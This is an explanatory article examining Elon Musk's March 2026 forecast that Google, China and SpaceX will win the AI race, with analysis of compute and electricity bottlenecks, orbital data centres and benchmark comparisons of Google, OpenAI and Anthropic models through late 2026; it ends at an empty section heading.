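# Musk's March 2026 forecast that Google, China and SpaceX will win the AI race

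## What Musk wrote in March 2026

On 19 March 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, predicted on his social network X who would win the AI race, the competition to build and run the most capable AI systems. He wrote that "Google will win the AI race in the West" and named "China on Earth and SpaceX in space" as the other winners. Musk offered no further details, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Picks His Winners In The Global AI Race*, and he did not say what would count as winning.

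The sentence can be read in several ways, some much bolder than others. Musk wrote it in reply to someone else's complaint, at the end of a week in which he had made other predictions about AI, mostly about his own company. Those earlier posts supply some of what he left out on the 19th, but they are also hard to reconcile with parts of what he wrote that day.

### The complaint about Gemini

Musk was answering Bindu Reddy, who co-founded and runs the AI company Abacus.AI. According to TWIML AI's *Bindu Reddy*, she was head of product for Google Apps, which included Docs and Slides, then ran a start-up that Uber bought, and later managed AI services at Amazon's cloud division. She complained that Gemini 3.0, a model from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had disappointed and that people still used version 2.5. Inshorts' *Indian-origin ex-Google exec criticises firm for lagging in AI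 race* quotes her asking why Google did not drop "all side hustles" and train "100 models from 100 teams in parallel", then keep whichever pairing of model and team turned out decent.

The proposal was about how to allocate compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog, the International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. A company has limited compute at any moment, so if it does a hundred training runs at once, each must be smaller. Reddy was in effect asking Google to accept smaller runs in order to try more approaches, in the hope that one of the hundred teams would find a better way to build a model.

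It is debatable whether Gemini 3.0 deserved the complaint. When Google launched it in November 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it the company's "most intelligent model", and Fortune (2025) reported that it was better at coding and reasoning than its predecessor. But a user on Google's developer forum wrote in *The best of the worst* that there was "almost no meaningful difference" from 2.5 Pro apart from more reasoning. A model can easily improve on tests without seeming better in daily use, and one forum post is thin evidence about users in general. Google had also already superseded the model Reddy was criticising. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been out since 19 February, according to PingPong Homelab wiki's *Google Gemini*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.

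Musk took up none of this. Reddy had asked how Google should organise its research, and he told her who would win.

### Musk's own entry in the race

Musk is a competitor in this race. He founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in March 2023, and on 2 February 2026 he announced that SpaceX was acquiring it. *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The combined company owns Grok, X and the Starlink satellite network. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July.

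Musk's stated reason for the purchase was to build data centres in orbit. He wrote in the announcement that space-based AI is in the long term "obviously the only way to scale", and Fortune (2026) also cited his estimate that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute within two or three years. Another possible reason was financial, since SpaceX had earned around $8 billion in 2025 before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, while xAI was reportedly losing enormous sums. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* compared the deal with Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, another money-losing Musk company with a far-off vision. Michael Sobel of the investment firm Scenic Management said investors mostly trusted Musk but were hesitant about a combination of several companies.

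Because of the February merger, "SpaceX" in Musk's March posts about AI includes xAI and Grok.

### The posts of 12 to 16 March

On Thursday 12 March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". On the same day Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw xAI's image generation, announced that he had left, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, counted nine of the eleven co-founders other than Musk as gone. (Counts vary a little. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* has ten of twelve in its text and six in its summary line.)

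xAI had also reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI agent that could do any white-collar job, after its leader left within weeks of being appointed. Musk told a conference that week that "Grok is currently behind in coding". xAI hired two people from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, and Musk said he was going back through rejected job applications and apologised to the applicants. He had presented the departures from xAI as part of a planned reorganisation, saying that some people suit the early stage of a venture better than the later ones. The Next Web noted that this was at least the second time he had announced a rebuild from the foundations.

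Two days later, on 14 March, he made a forecast about the same company. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had ranked AI developers using benchmarks and press reports, and Teslarati's *Elon Musk teases crazy outlook for xAI against its competitors* (2026) gives the ranking in full:

| Developers | Wildeford's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | virtually level at the top |
| xAI, Meta | about 7 months behind |
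| Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba (all Chinese) | about 9 months behind |
| Mistral (French) | about 18 months behind |

Wildeford quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who wrote that frontier models "are really a three way race at this point". *The AI Frontier Narrows*, from gentic.news, reproduces Mollick's post. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. "Months behind" means the time a developer needs to reach the level the leaders have already reached.

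Musk replied that xAI would "catch up this year", two days after saying that the company needed rebuilding. By 2029, he said, it would "exceed them all by such a long distance" that people would need the James Webb Space Telescope to see who was second. The promise about 2026 was itself demanding. From 14 March, xAI had a little over nine and a half months until the end of the year. To close a seven-month gap in that time, it had to make about sixteen and a half months of progress at the leaders' pace, which meant moving about 1.7 times as fast as they did.

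He might have disputed the ranking instead, and he would have had some evidence. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, reported scores for March 2026 from Arena, a site where people compare models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, with Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. The scale follows chess ratings, in which a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of votes equal to

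$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Anthropic's 8-point lead over xAI therefore means it would win about 51 votes in 100 against xAI, and its 79-point lead over DeepSeek means it would win about 61. By that measure, a user would not notice that xAI was behind. But Arena voters reward answers they like, and many aren't testing models on the hard coding tasks where Musk had just admitted that Grok lagged. Wildeford's ranking fits that admission better than the Arena scores do.

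Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. When Musk predicted on 19 March that China would win the AI race on Earth, its developers had not led at any point in the previous three years.

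Musk made his largest claim of the week on Monday 16 March. He partly agreed with a post that said Google DeepMind would win the AI race, writing: "For a few years, then SpaceX will far exceed everyone combined." He later corrected the last two words to "everyone else combined", as Sri (2026) recorded in *SpaceX Will 'Far Exceed Everyone Combined' In AI Race, Says Elon Musk*. The correction matters because "everyone" includes SpaceX, and no company can exceed a total that includes it. The corrected claim has a definite meaning once a quantity to measure is chosen. To exceed all its rivals combined, SpaceX would need more than half of the world's total of that quantity, and to "far exceed" them it would need well over half.

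A remark from February suggests that Musk's claim of 16 March is about who will own the most computing capacity, which need not mean that SpaceX will have the best model. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he was asked whether SpaceX would become a hyperscaler (a company that runs data centres on the largest scale). He said that within about five years it would launch "more AI than the cumulative amount on earth of everything else combined". Rockets launch hardware, so in February he was counting compute, and the near-identical phrase in March suggests that he still was. In February he also said that the prediction held "if some of my predictions come true", a condition he left out in March.

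Investors were paying attention to Musk's comments, though they hadn't asked for them, as SpaceX was only months from selling shares to the public. In another reply, reported on March 16, he responded to a post suggesting that AI-focused companies could crush everyone else. He wrote, "Not saying I necessarily want this to happen, just that it will."

### Headlines and replies

Several news reports gave a somewhat different forecast from the one Musk had posted. NDTV's headline ended with "And It's Not xAI Or ChatGPT". Musk had not mentioned xAI, but one of his three winners, SpaceX, had owned it for six weeks. NDTV also took him to mean that China would keep control of AI "within its own sphere", a much weaker claim than winning on Earth. NDTV connected SpaceX's part with automation and deep-space exploration, but Musk's own statements since February point to satellites that do AI computing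 for customers on the ground.

Inshorts described Musk in its headline as defending Google. He did dispute the idea that Google was losing, at least in the West. But he didn't answer Reddy's criticisms of Gemini, and a forecast that limits Google to one of three regions is a modest defence. The headline on Sri's article about the 16 March post included Musk's boast but omitted his opening words, "For a few years", in which he conceded the near future to Google. The article itself includes both the concession and the correction.

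Some people who replied on X pointed to weaknesses in Musk's predictions. One asked whether he was saying that Grok was already out of the race. His post of 14 March suggests he was not, since he predicted there that Grok's maker would catch up within the year. Another thought that a quantum AI start-up might "come out of nowhere and surprise everyone". Under the 14 March post, someone had brought up Musk's 2023 promise about Tesla's self-driving software, which was still short of full autonomy three years later.

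NDTV quoted a user who feared that Musk was right about China and asked, "How does Google win in the West if China wins the Earth?" The West is part of the Earth, so if both victories are of the same kind, China's should include the West. There are at least three ways to resolve this apparent contradiction.

One reading is that the regions are nested. Google would then be the best Western company, China would be ahead of Google and so best on Earth, and SpaceX would beat them both once orbit was included. This is the natural reading and the boldest, because Chinese developers would have to overtake all the American ones on the ground. "On Earth" could also mean everywhere outside the West. That removes the contradiction but makes the forecast much less interesting, since Chinese companies could win simply by selling more in countries where American ones sell less. Or the three victories might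 come one after another. The post of 16 March describes a sequence in which Google DeepMind leads for a few years and SpaceX leads after that, but China is not in it.

Nothing Musk posted that week shows which reading is correct. In August he called China "by far the strongest competitor in AI", according to Webull's *Elon Musk Says China Is ‘By Far’ Strongest AI Competitor*. This gives the nested reading some support but doesn't establish it, because the strongest competitor can still lose.

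### What the forecast leaves undefined

Musk did not define winning, which is the largest gap in his forecast. In March 2026 voters on Arena slightly preferred Anthropic's answers, while Wildeford's ranking, which Musk had replied to five days before his forecast, put Google, Anthropic and OpenAI level on capability. Revenue, number of users or installed compute could each have produced another order. Musk's choice of Google is hard to assess without knowing which measure he meant, and he gave no reason for preferring it to Anthropic or OpenAI.

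"The West" could mean where a company comes from or where its customers live. If it means where a company comes from, SpaceX is Western too, and it is hard to see how Google wins the West while SpaceX outweighs everyone else combined, unless Google's win is temporary or machines in orbit do not count as Western. If it means where customers live, SpaceX's success "in space" would show up as sales in Google's region, because AI satellites send their results to people on Earth, many of them in America and Europe. The forecast seems to define winning in space by where the computers are and to use some other criterion for the West.

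Musk's forecast of 19 March has no deadline, so it can only be tested against the dates in his neighbouring posts. In those, he predicted that xAI would catch up by the end of 2026 and be far ahead by 2029, and that Google DeepMind would lead for "a few years". He kept roughly to the 2029 date in May, when he asked critics to wait three years and see where things stood. He pointed out that SpaceX too "had achieved nothing of note after 3 years", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older*.

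Musk has been less consistent about who is currently ahead. In September 2025 he said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". In July 2026 he wrote that he had been "clearly wrong" and that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). The post doesn't refute his March forecast, which was about who will eventually win, but that forecast had left out Anthropic, a Western company. Musk's own company had promised to catch up in 2026. The testing service Artificial Analysis ranked its Grok 4.5, released in July, behind three Anthropic models and ahead of every other developer's models, according to the Washington Examiner. In August the headline of Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) credited him with a comeback, but not with having caught up.

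## The reasoning: chips, electricity and power from space

Musk gave no argument for his forecast, so his reasoning can only be reconstructed from other things he said. The most useful is a reply he wrote on X in the same few days to a user who expected AI hardware to become more expensive. "The limiting factor will shift from chips to energy on Earth," Musk wrote, and then "back to chips when space solar (star) power is unlocked". A limiting factor is the input in shortest supply, which caps output however plentiful the other inputs are.

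The remark mentions no company or country, but it describes three periods, and each suits one of Musk's three winners. Google has a lot of chips, China has a lot of electricity, and SpaceX has the rockets that could carry chips and solar panels into orbit. On this reading, the three would win one after another.

### Where the parts of the argument come from

Musk had picked Google before. On 13 August 2025 he wrote that it was ahead of everyone in compute and data "for now, so currently has the highest probability" of leading, as Investing.com reported in *Musk says Google has ‘highest probability’ of being AI leader for now* (2025). The "so" shows that he was inferring who would lead from who had the most compute. He made an exception for "real-world AI", presumably the kind used in Tesla's cars and robots. He also thought the position might change in a few years, according to GMX's *Elon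 Musk*.

Later that month he called China his strongest competitor. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI challenge* (2025) lists his reasons as electricity and hardware manufacturing, in which it includes semiconductors. Semiconductors are a doubtful advantage for China in AI, since Musk himself said six months later that it could not make the most advanced chips because it could not buy the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print them.

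In January 2026 Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos that electrical power was the limiting factor for AI. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that, perhaps within the year, "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on". China did not have this problem, according to the headline of Rogelberg (2026), *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reproduces a stronger claim from the February merger announcement, that power plants on Earth could not meet AI's demand "even in the near term" without hardship for communities and the environment.

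Musk gave the fullest version of this reasoning in *Elon Musk*, a long interview the same week with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said that chip output was rising exponentially while electricity output outside China was almost flat. Collison asked why data centres could not build their own power plants. Musk answered that xAI had done so, with great difficulty, and that others would struggle to copy it because turbine makers had sold their output through 2030 and only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. Solar power on the ground, he said, was held back by tariffs of several hundred per cent and by permit requirements.

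Musk's proposed solution to the power shortage was to put AI in orbit, where he said a solar panel yields about five times as much power as on the ground and needs no batteries. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within 36 months, probably closer to 30. He expected chips to become scarce again once launching AI into orbit had ended the power shortage.

Near the end of the conversation, Musk said that AI companies are rarely more than about six months apart because people take their ideas with them when they change companies. He said that "whichever company can scale hardware the fastest will be the leader."

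### The argument as a formula

A company can only use chips that it both owns and can power. Its usable compute *U* is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

$$U=\min(C,\,P)$$

*C* is the power that all of a company's chips would need if they ran at once, and *P* is the power the company can get, both in gigawatts. Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that about 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors need a gigawatt of generating capacity, or three kilowatts each, after allowing for networking, cooling on the hottest day and generators that are out of service. At that rate, a company with 3.3 million of them would have a *C* of 10.

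Take two companies, with invented numbers in gigawatts:

| | Chips owned | Power available | Usable compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, at first | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| B, at first | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| A, after doubling its chips | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| B, after doubling its chips | 10 | 20 | 10 |

At first, A runs 6 gigawatts' worth of chips and B runs 5. After both double the chips they own, B runs 10 and A still runs 6, because A has no power for its new chips and leaves them in the warehouse. A still owns twice as many chips as B. To overtake A, B only needed to own more chips than A could power, which in this example means more than 6 gigawatts' worth.

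If A stands for Google and B for China's developers, the lead could pass from Google to China in this way without any Chinese advance in chip design. While chips are scarce, everyone has enough power, and the company with the most chips leads. As chips become plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever has spare electricity. Power from orbit would then raise *P* for anyone who could launch satellites, and SpaceX launches more of them than anyone else.

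### Where the sequence is weak

In the example, B (China) overtakes A only because it doubles its chips. If B had stayed at 5, A would have kept its lead however much electricity B had. Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that China would be making "pretty compelling chips in three or four years", which from February 2026 means 2029 or 2030. But he also expected orbit to be the cheapest place for AI by early 2029 at the latest. By his dates, China would get good chips at about the time electricity on the ground stopped being decisive. China could still lead for a while, because orbit would not have the most computers as soon as it became the cheapest place to put them. Musk thought it would take five years for the AI launched each year to exceed all the AI on Earth.

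The case for SpaceX has a similar problem. If SpaceX has unlimited power in orbit but chips for only 4 gigawatts, it has 4 gigawatts of usable compute and is in last place. Company A has the most to gain from orbital power because it has 14 gigawatts of idle chips. If it could buy launches or put up its own satellites, its usable compute would rise from 6 to 20 gigawatts and it would lead again. Google is already working on this through Project Suncatcher, which would put AI chips on solar-powered satellites and could launch a prototype in 2027 (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*).

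So cheap power in orbit alone would not make SpaceX the winner. SpaceX would also need more chips than its rivals, or a way to keep them out of orbit. In a conversation with SpaceX's Dan Huot, transcribed by The Singju Post, Musk added launch to the same formula, listing three requirements for AI in space: mass to orbit, solar power with radiators, and an equal quantity of chips. At the 100 kilowatts per ton he assumed in February, launching a million tons a year would carry 100 gigawatts, but only if someone had made 100 gigawatts of chips.

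Musk plans to make the chips himself. On 22 March, three days after the forecast, Carlson and Grush (2026) reported in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* on Terafab, his plan to manufacture chips for robots, AI and data centres in space. He had told Dwarkesh Patel that he wanted 100 gigawatts of chips by 2030, or about 100 million chips at a kilowatt each. He had also said that a new chip factory takes about five years to reach volume production, that he did not yet know how to build one, and that "we could just flounder in failure". Counting from February 2026, five years would put volume production in 2031, after his 2030 target.

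A last problem is that Musk had earlier predicted a different leader for the period when electricity is scarce. In the February interview, he said xAI would probably lead because it could turn on more chips, faster, than other companies could. That claim was about data centres on the ground, where six weeks later he predicted China would win. He may have been comparing xAI only with American companies in February, or he may have changed his mind.

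### Will electricity run short at all?

In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published six days before the forecast, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, disagreed with Musk about the bottleneck. He argued that America can add power much more easily than the world can add chips. Only three companies make the most efficient gas turbines, but he was tracking 16 suppliers of gas-fired generators, including converted aircraft and ship engines, with hundreds of gigawatts on order for data centres. He also said batteries could free up about a fifth of the American grid's capacity, which sits idle except at peak demand.

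These alternatives cost more, but he thought this hardly mattered. Some need $3,500 of investment per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for the best turbines. But if the price of power doubled, an hour on one of Nvidia's older Hopper chips would cost about $1.50 instead of $1.40, a rise of 7 per cent. Dwarkesh Patel had told Musk in February that energy is only 10 to 15 per cent of the cost of owning a data centre. Musk replied that the problem was getting electricity at all. This is a good reply if no other source exists, but if sixteen suppliers sell more expensive engines, a buyer for whom power is a small part of the bill can pay more.

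If Dylan Patel is right, *P* stays above *C* for everyone who can pay, and usable compute depends only on the number of chips. China would then have no period of leading because of its electricity supply, and orbital data centres would compete with those on the ground for the same chips. Patel expected chip makers to produce about 200 gigawatts' worth of chips a year by 2030, wherever they are used, and did not expect data centres in space to make sense this decade.

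Some evidence supports Musk. Fortune reported that two large data centres in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years for lack of electricity. But that shortage is in one town, and a company that can choose its site can build in Texas. Dylan Patel thought builders would face the fewest obstacles there, though he conceded that permits and a lack of electricians would slow them down. Musk also sells rocket launches, so he benefits if people believe that Earth can no longer meet AI's needs.

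### Two plainer readings

Although the sequence explains the forecast well, Musk named places ("in the West", "on Earth" and "in space") and didn't mention time. Perhaps he meant only that each winner would be strongest in its own area.

The February interview partly supports this. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether China would dominate AI and manufacturing unless America achieved something like a miracle in robotics. "In the absence of breakthrough innovations in the US, China will utterly dominate," Musk said. He then described what it would take to scale AI in space, including humanoid robots and a million tons a year to orbit, and said of a launcher on the Moon, "I call it winning, big time." In this picture, China wins on Earth by default because it makes more of almost everything, and America's alternative is to expand into space. Google would be the best of the Western companies that stay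 on Earth. All three could win at the same time, and China's victory would depend on its whole industrial base, including electricity.

The forecast could also have been a quip. Each prize in it is bigger than the one before, and Musk gives the biggest to SpaceX, in a region where it has few competitors. He was answering a complaint about Gemini on social media, and a joke would explain why he didn't define his terms. But he had staked a merger on AI in orbit the month before. In August, on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, he told investors that its rocket engineers gave it an advantage in building data centres, like "the New York Yankees going in and playing a Little League team". SpaceX had spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in the previous quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

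Reading the forecast as a division of territory fits Musk's words best, but reading it as a sequence, with Google first, then China, then SpaceX, makes a stronger argument. Musk never stated that order, and his post of 16 March went straight from Google to SpaceX, so China's place in the middle is the most speculative part of this reconstruction.

### Does compute decide who leads?

All of this assumes that the developer with the most usable compute will win. There is good evidence that compute matters a great deal. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted an equation of this form, where *y* is a model's score as a fraction and *c*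 its training compute:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=\text{constant}+0.79\log_{10}c+\text{period}+\text{developer}+\text{model}$$

The "period" term measures algorithmic progress that everyone shares. The "developer" term measures whatever makes one company's models consistently better for the same compute, and the "model" term covers what remains. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which raises a model's share of right answers from 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

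Compute contributed most to the performance of the best models. It accounted for 77 per cent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the earliest part of the data, and 88 per cent of that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the latest. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues concluded that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute.

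But this result is mainly about how the frontier moved over two years, while a race is about how rivals differ at one moment. By the same equation, compute is much less decisive in that comparison. In the invented example, B had 10 gigawatts and A had 6. If both spent the same share on training, B's advantage of 1.67 times would lift a score of 50 per cent to about 54. Mertens and colleagues also found that models from the same developer differed in how well they used their compute, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and the 10th percentile. An advantage of that size would lift the same score from 50 to about 78. The spread is probably smaller among frontier models, and some of it will be error in the data, since the compute figures for many proprietary models are estimates. Even so, a company with somewhat less compute and a better training run could easily be ahead.

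The study also left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering and are now the most advanced models. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten they had, compute was still the largest factor but explained less.

Developers short of chips can hope to catch up through better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, while the compute behind the largest models grows about fivefold. At those rates, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute could reach the leader's present level through algorithms alone in roughly 11 to 28 months, though the leader would also have advanced by then.

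That calculation may be too favorable to the smaller developer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Together the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, a tiny part of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gain they could account for came from two changes whose benefits increase with compute. The larger was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word after another, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If most algorithmic progress is like this, it most helps developers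 who already have plenty of compute, which strengthens Musk's premise.

Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, though, so the figures for big models are extrapolations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers the same possibility but leaves it untested for lack of frontier models trained at very different scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because large computers were what they had. Developers who faced a lasting shortage of chips, as China's more or less do, might look for different algorithms.

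How long a compute lead lasts also depends on what people measure, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, showed mathematically. They compared a developer whose effective compute grows by a factor *b* each year with a poorer one whose compute grows by a smaller factor *a*. If *P*(*C*) is performance at compute *C*, the gap after *t* years is

$$P(b^tC_0)-P(a^tC_0)$$

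If the measure has a ceiling, such as 100 per cent on an exam, the gap shrinks to nothing because both developers end up near the top. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap is proportional to *t* and grows forever. Either can happen with the same skill, depending on how it is measured. A programmer who wants short pieces of code to be correct will eventually see no difference between the two developers, but one who wants to hand over ever longer projects will always see one. Musk's failure to define winning therefore affects his premise as well as his conclusion.

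The companies' standing doesn't neatly follow their compute either. In August 2025 Musk thought Google had the most compute, yet by July 2026 he was calling Anthropic the leader. He was proud of how quickly xAI had brought about a gigawatt of power online by February 2026, but a month later he was rebuilding the company because it had not been "built right". Compute may still decide the race over a decade, when hundredfold differences are possible. Musk's premise is also more plausible if winning means doing the most AI work for customers. He told Dwarkesh Patel that most AI compute would go to running models, which requires chips and power in bulk even if a company's model is only nearly the best.

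## Will Google win in the West?

To win in the West, Google would have to beat OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In late 2026 both had better models than Google by most measures. But Google caught up a good deal in the autumn, and neither rival can match its advertising income, so it could still win eventually, as Musk forecast. Musk did not say what winning meant, so capability, compute, users and revenue each need a separate look.

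### How Epoch AI scores models

A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near 100 per cent, and it can't separate them while they all score near zero. Epoch AI gets around this by fitting one equation to the results of many benchmarks together, more than 42 of them according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)*. If *C* is a model's capability and *D* is a benchmark's difficulty, the model's expected score is

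$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. On an invented benchmark with *D* = 169 and *a* = 0.1, a model at 174 should score about 62 per cent and a model at 166 about 43. Epoch estimates the difficulties from the results themselves, so a good score on a test that most models fail counts for more.

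Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is worth about 26 days of progress. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long a person would need.

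Gaps of two or three points don't mean much. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results come in, which changes the scores. When Lee compared the models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164. By late October they had 169 and 166. A single number also hides differences between subjects. In Lee's comparison, Astra was ahead in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. And developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which Epoch admits would inflate their scores.

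### How far behind Gemini 4 is

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026. It scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Epoch newsletter, 11 November), which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied.

| Developer | Model | Epoch Capabilities Index |
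| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly level with Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 |

Argon is therefore eight points behind Fable 5.2, or about seven months at the usual rate of progress. If scores still correspond to task length as they used to, Fable 5.2 can complete tasks about three times as long as Argon can.

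That probably overstates how far behind Google was by December, because it had released better models since Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon came out on 28 October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, presented it as Google's strongest model. It went straight to first place on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis. Linford (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests*, gives its score as 59 and notes that Artificial Analysis had just moved 60 per cent of the tests out of public view. Hidden tests are harder to train for, so the result deserves some credit. Google held first place for two weeks at most. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 was first with 65 by 11 November. A week later Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 and came third, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google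 continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Google looks weaker on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from Dylan Patel's firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis made the tasks with 14 specialist data companies, and they cover eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4 for Fable 5.2, 10.9 for Carbon, which came fifth, and 10.1 for Neon, which came sixth. If every task counts equally, Astra completed about 40 tasks and Carbon about 22. Carbon and Neon are less than two tasks apart, so their order isn't meaningful, but Astra's lead over both is large enough to take seriously. The scores may even understate that lead, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters block some biology and cybersecurity tasks that Google's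 models attempt.

Google does better in two other comparisons. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour office days. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Carbon 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the others completed less than 20 per cent. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, Neon scored 59 when run in Google's own coding tool, and Fable 5.2 scored 58 in Anthropic's.

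So Google is close to its rivals at ordinary coding and office work and further behind on hard specialist problems. Kan and colleagues explain the difference by saying that most people who praise Neon online aren't giving it hard enough problems. That may be right, though they also sell a newsletter that benefits from the benchmark's credibility. A model that does well on the problems people actually have is still valuable.

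None of the three companies is near a finish line, either. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with the November models, and still none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

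### Was Reddy right about Gemini 3?

Bindu Reddy complained in March that Gemini 3.0 had disappointed and that people still used version 2.5. She was wrong about its performance on benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index, compared with 146 for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a gain of eight points in about five months, and the usual rate of progress would have produced six.

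There is less evidence from users, but it doesn't support her much. One developer on Google's forum saw almost no improvement. On Arena, Google's best model would have won about 49 votes in 100 against Anthropic's in March. Some people may well have stayed with 2.5 out of habit or because they liked its style, but most voters evidently didn't much mind its replacement.

Her complaint fits the following six months much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, had 156 points in a mid-year summary by FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to research forecasts. In early September Google's newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had 157. The two aren't quite comparable, because Flash models are Google's lighter and cheaper line, but Google had no newer top-tier model. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, describes "a long gap at the top of Google's model lineup". Over the same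 period Anthropic went from Fable 5, at 161, to Fable 5.1.

FutureSearch also writes that Google's leaders admitted the company was behind in agentic coding, in which a model completes programming jobs by itself, and that Google reportedly scrapped and rebuilt part of Gemini 3.5 Pro as a result. SemiAnalysis published a newsletter predicting Gemini's demise. Kan and colleagues wrote "Clearly we were wrong" in November, after Google had released four models in seven weeks. A forecast based on Google's form in August would have looked badly wrong by October, and the same could happen to one based on its form in December.

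### Compute, users and revenue

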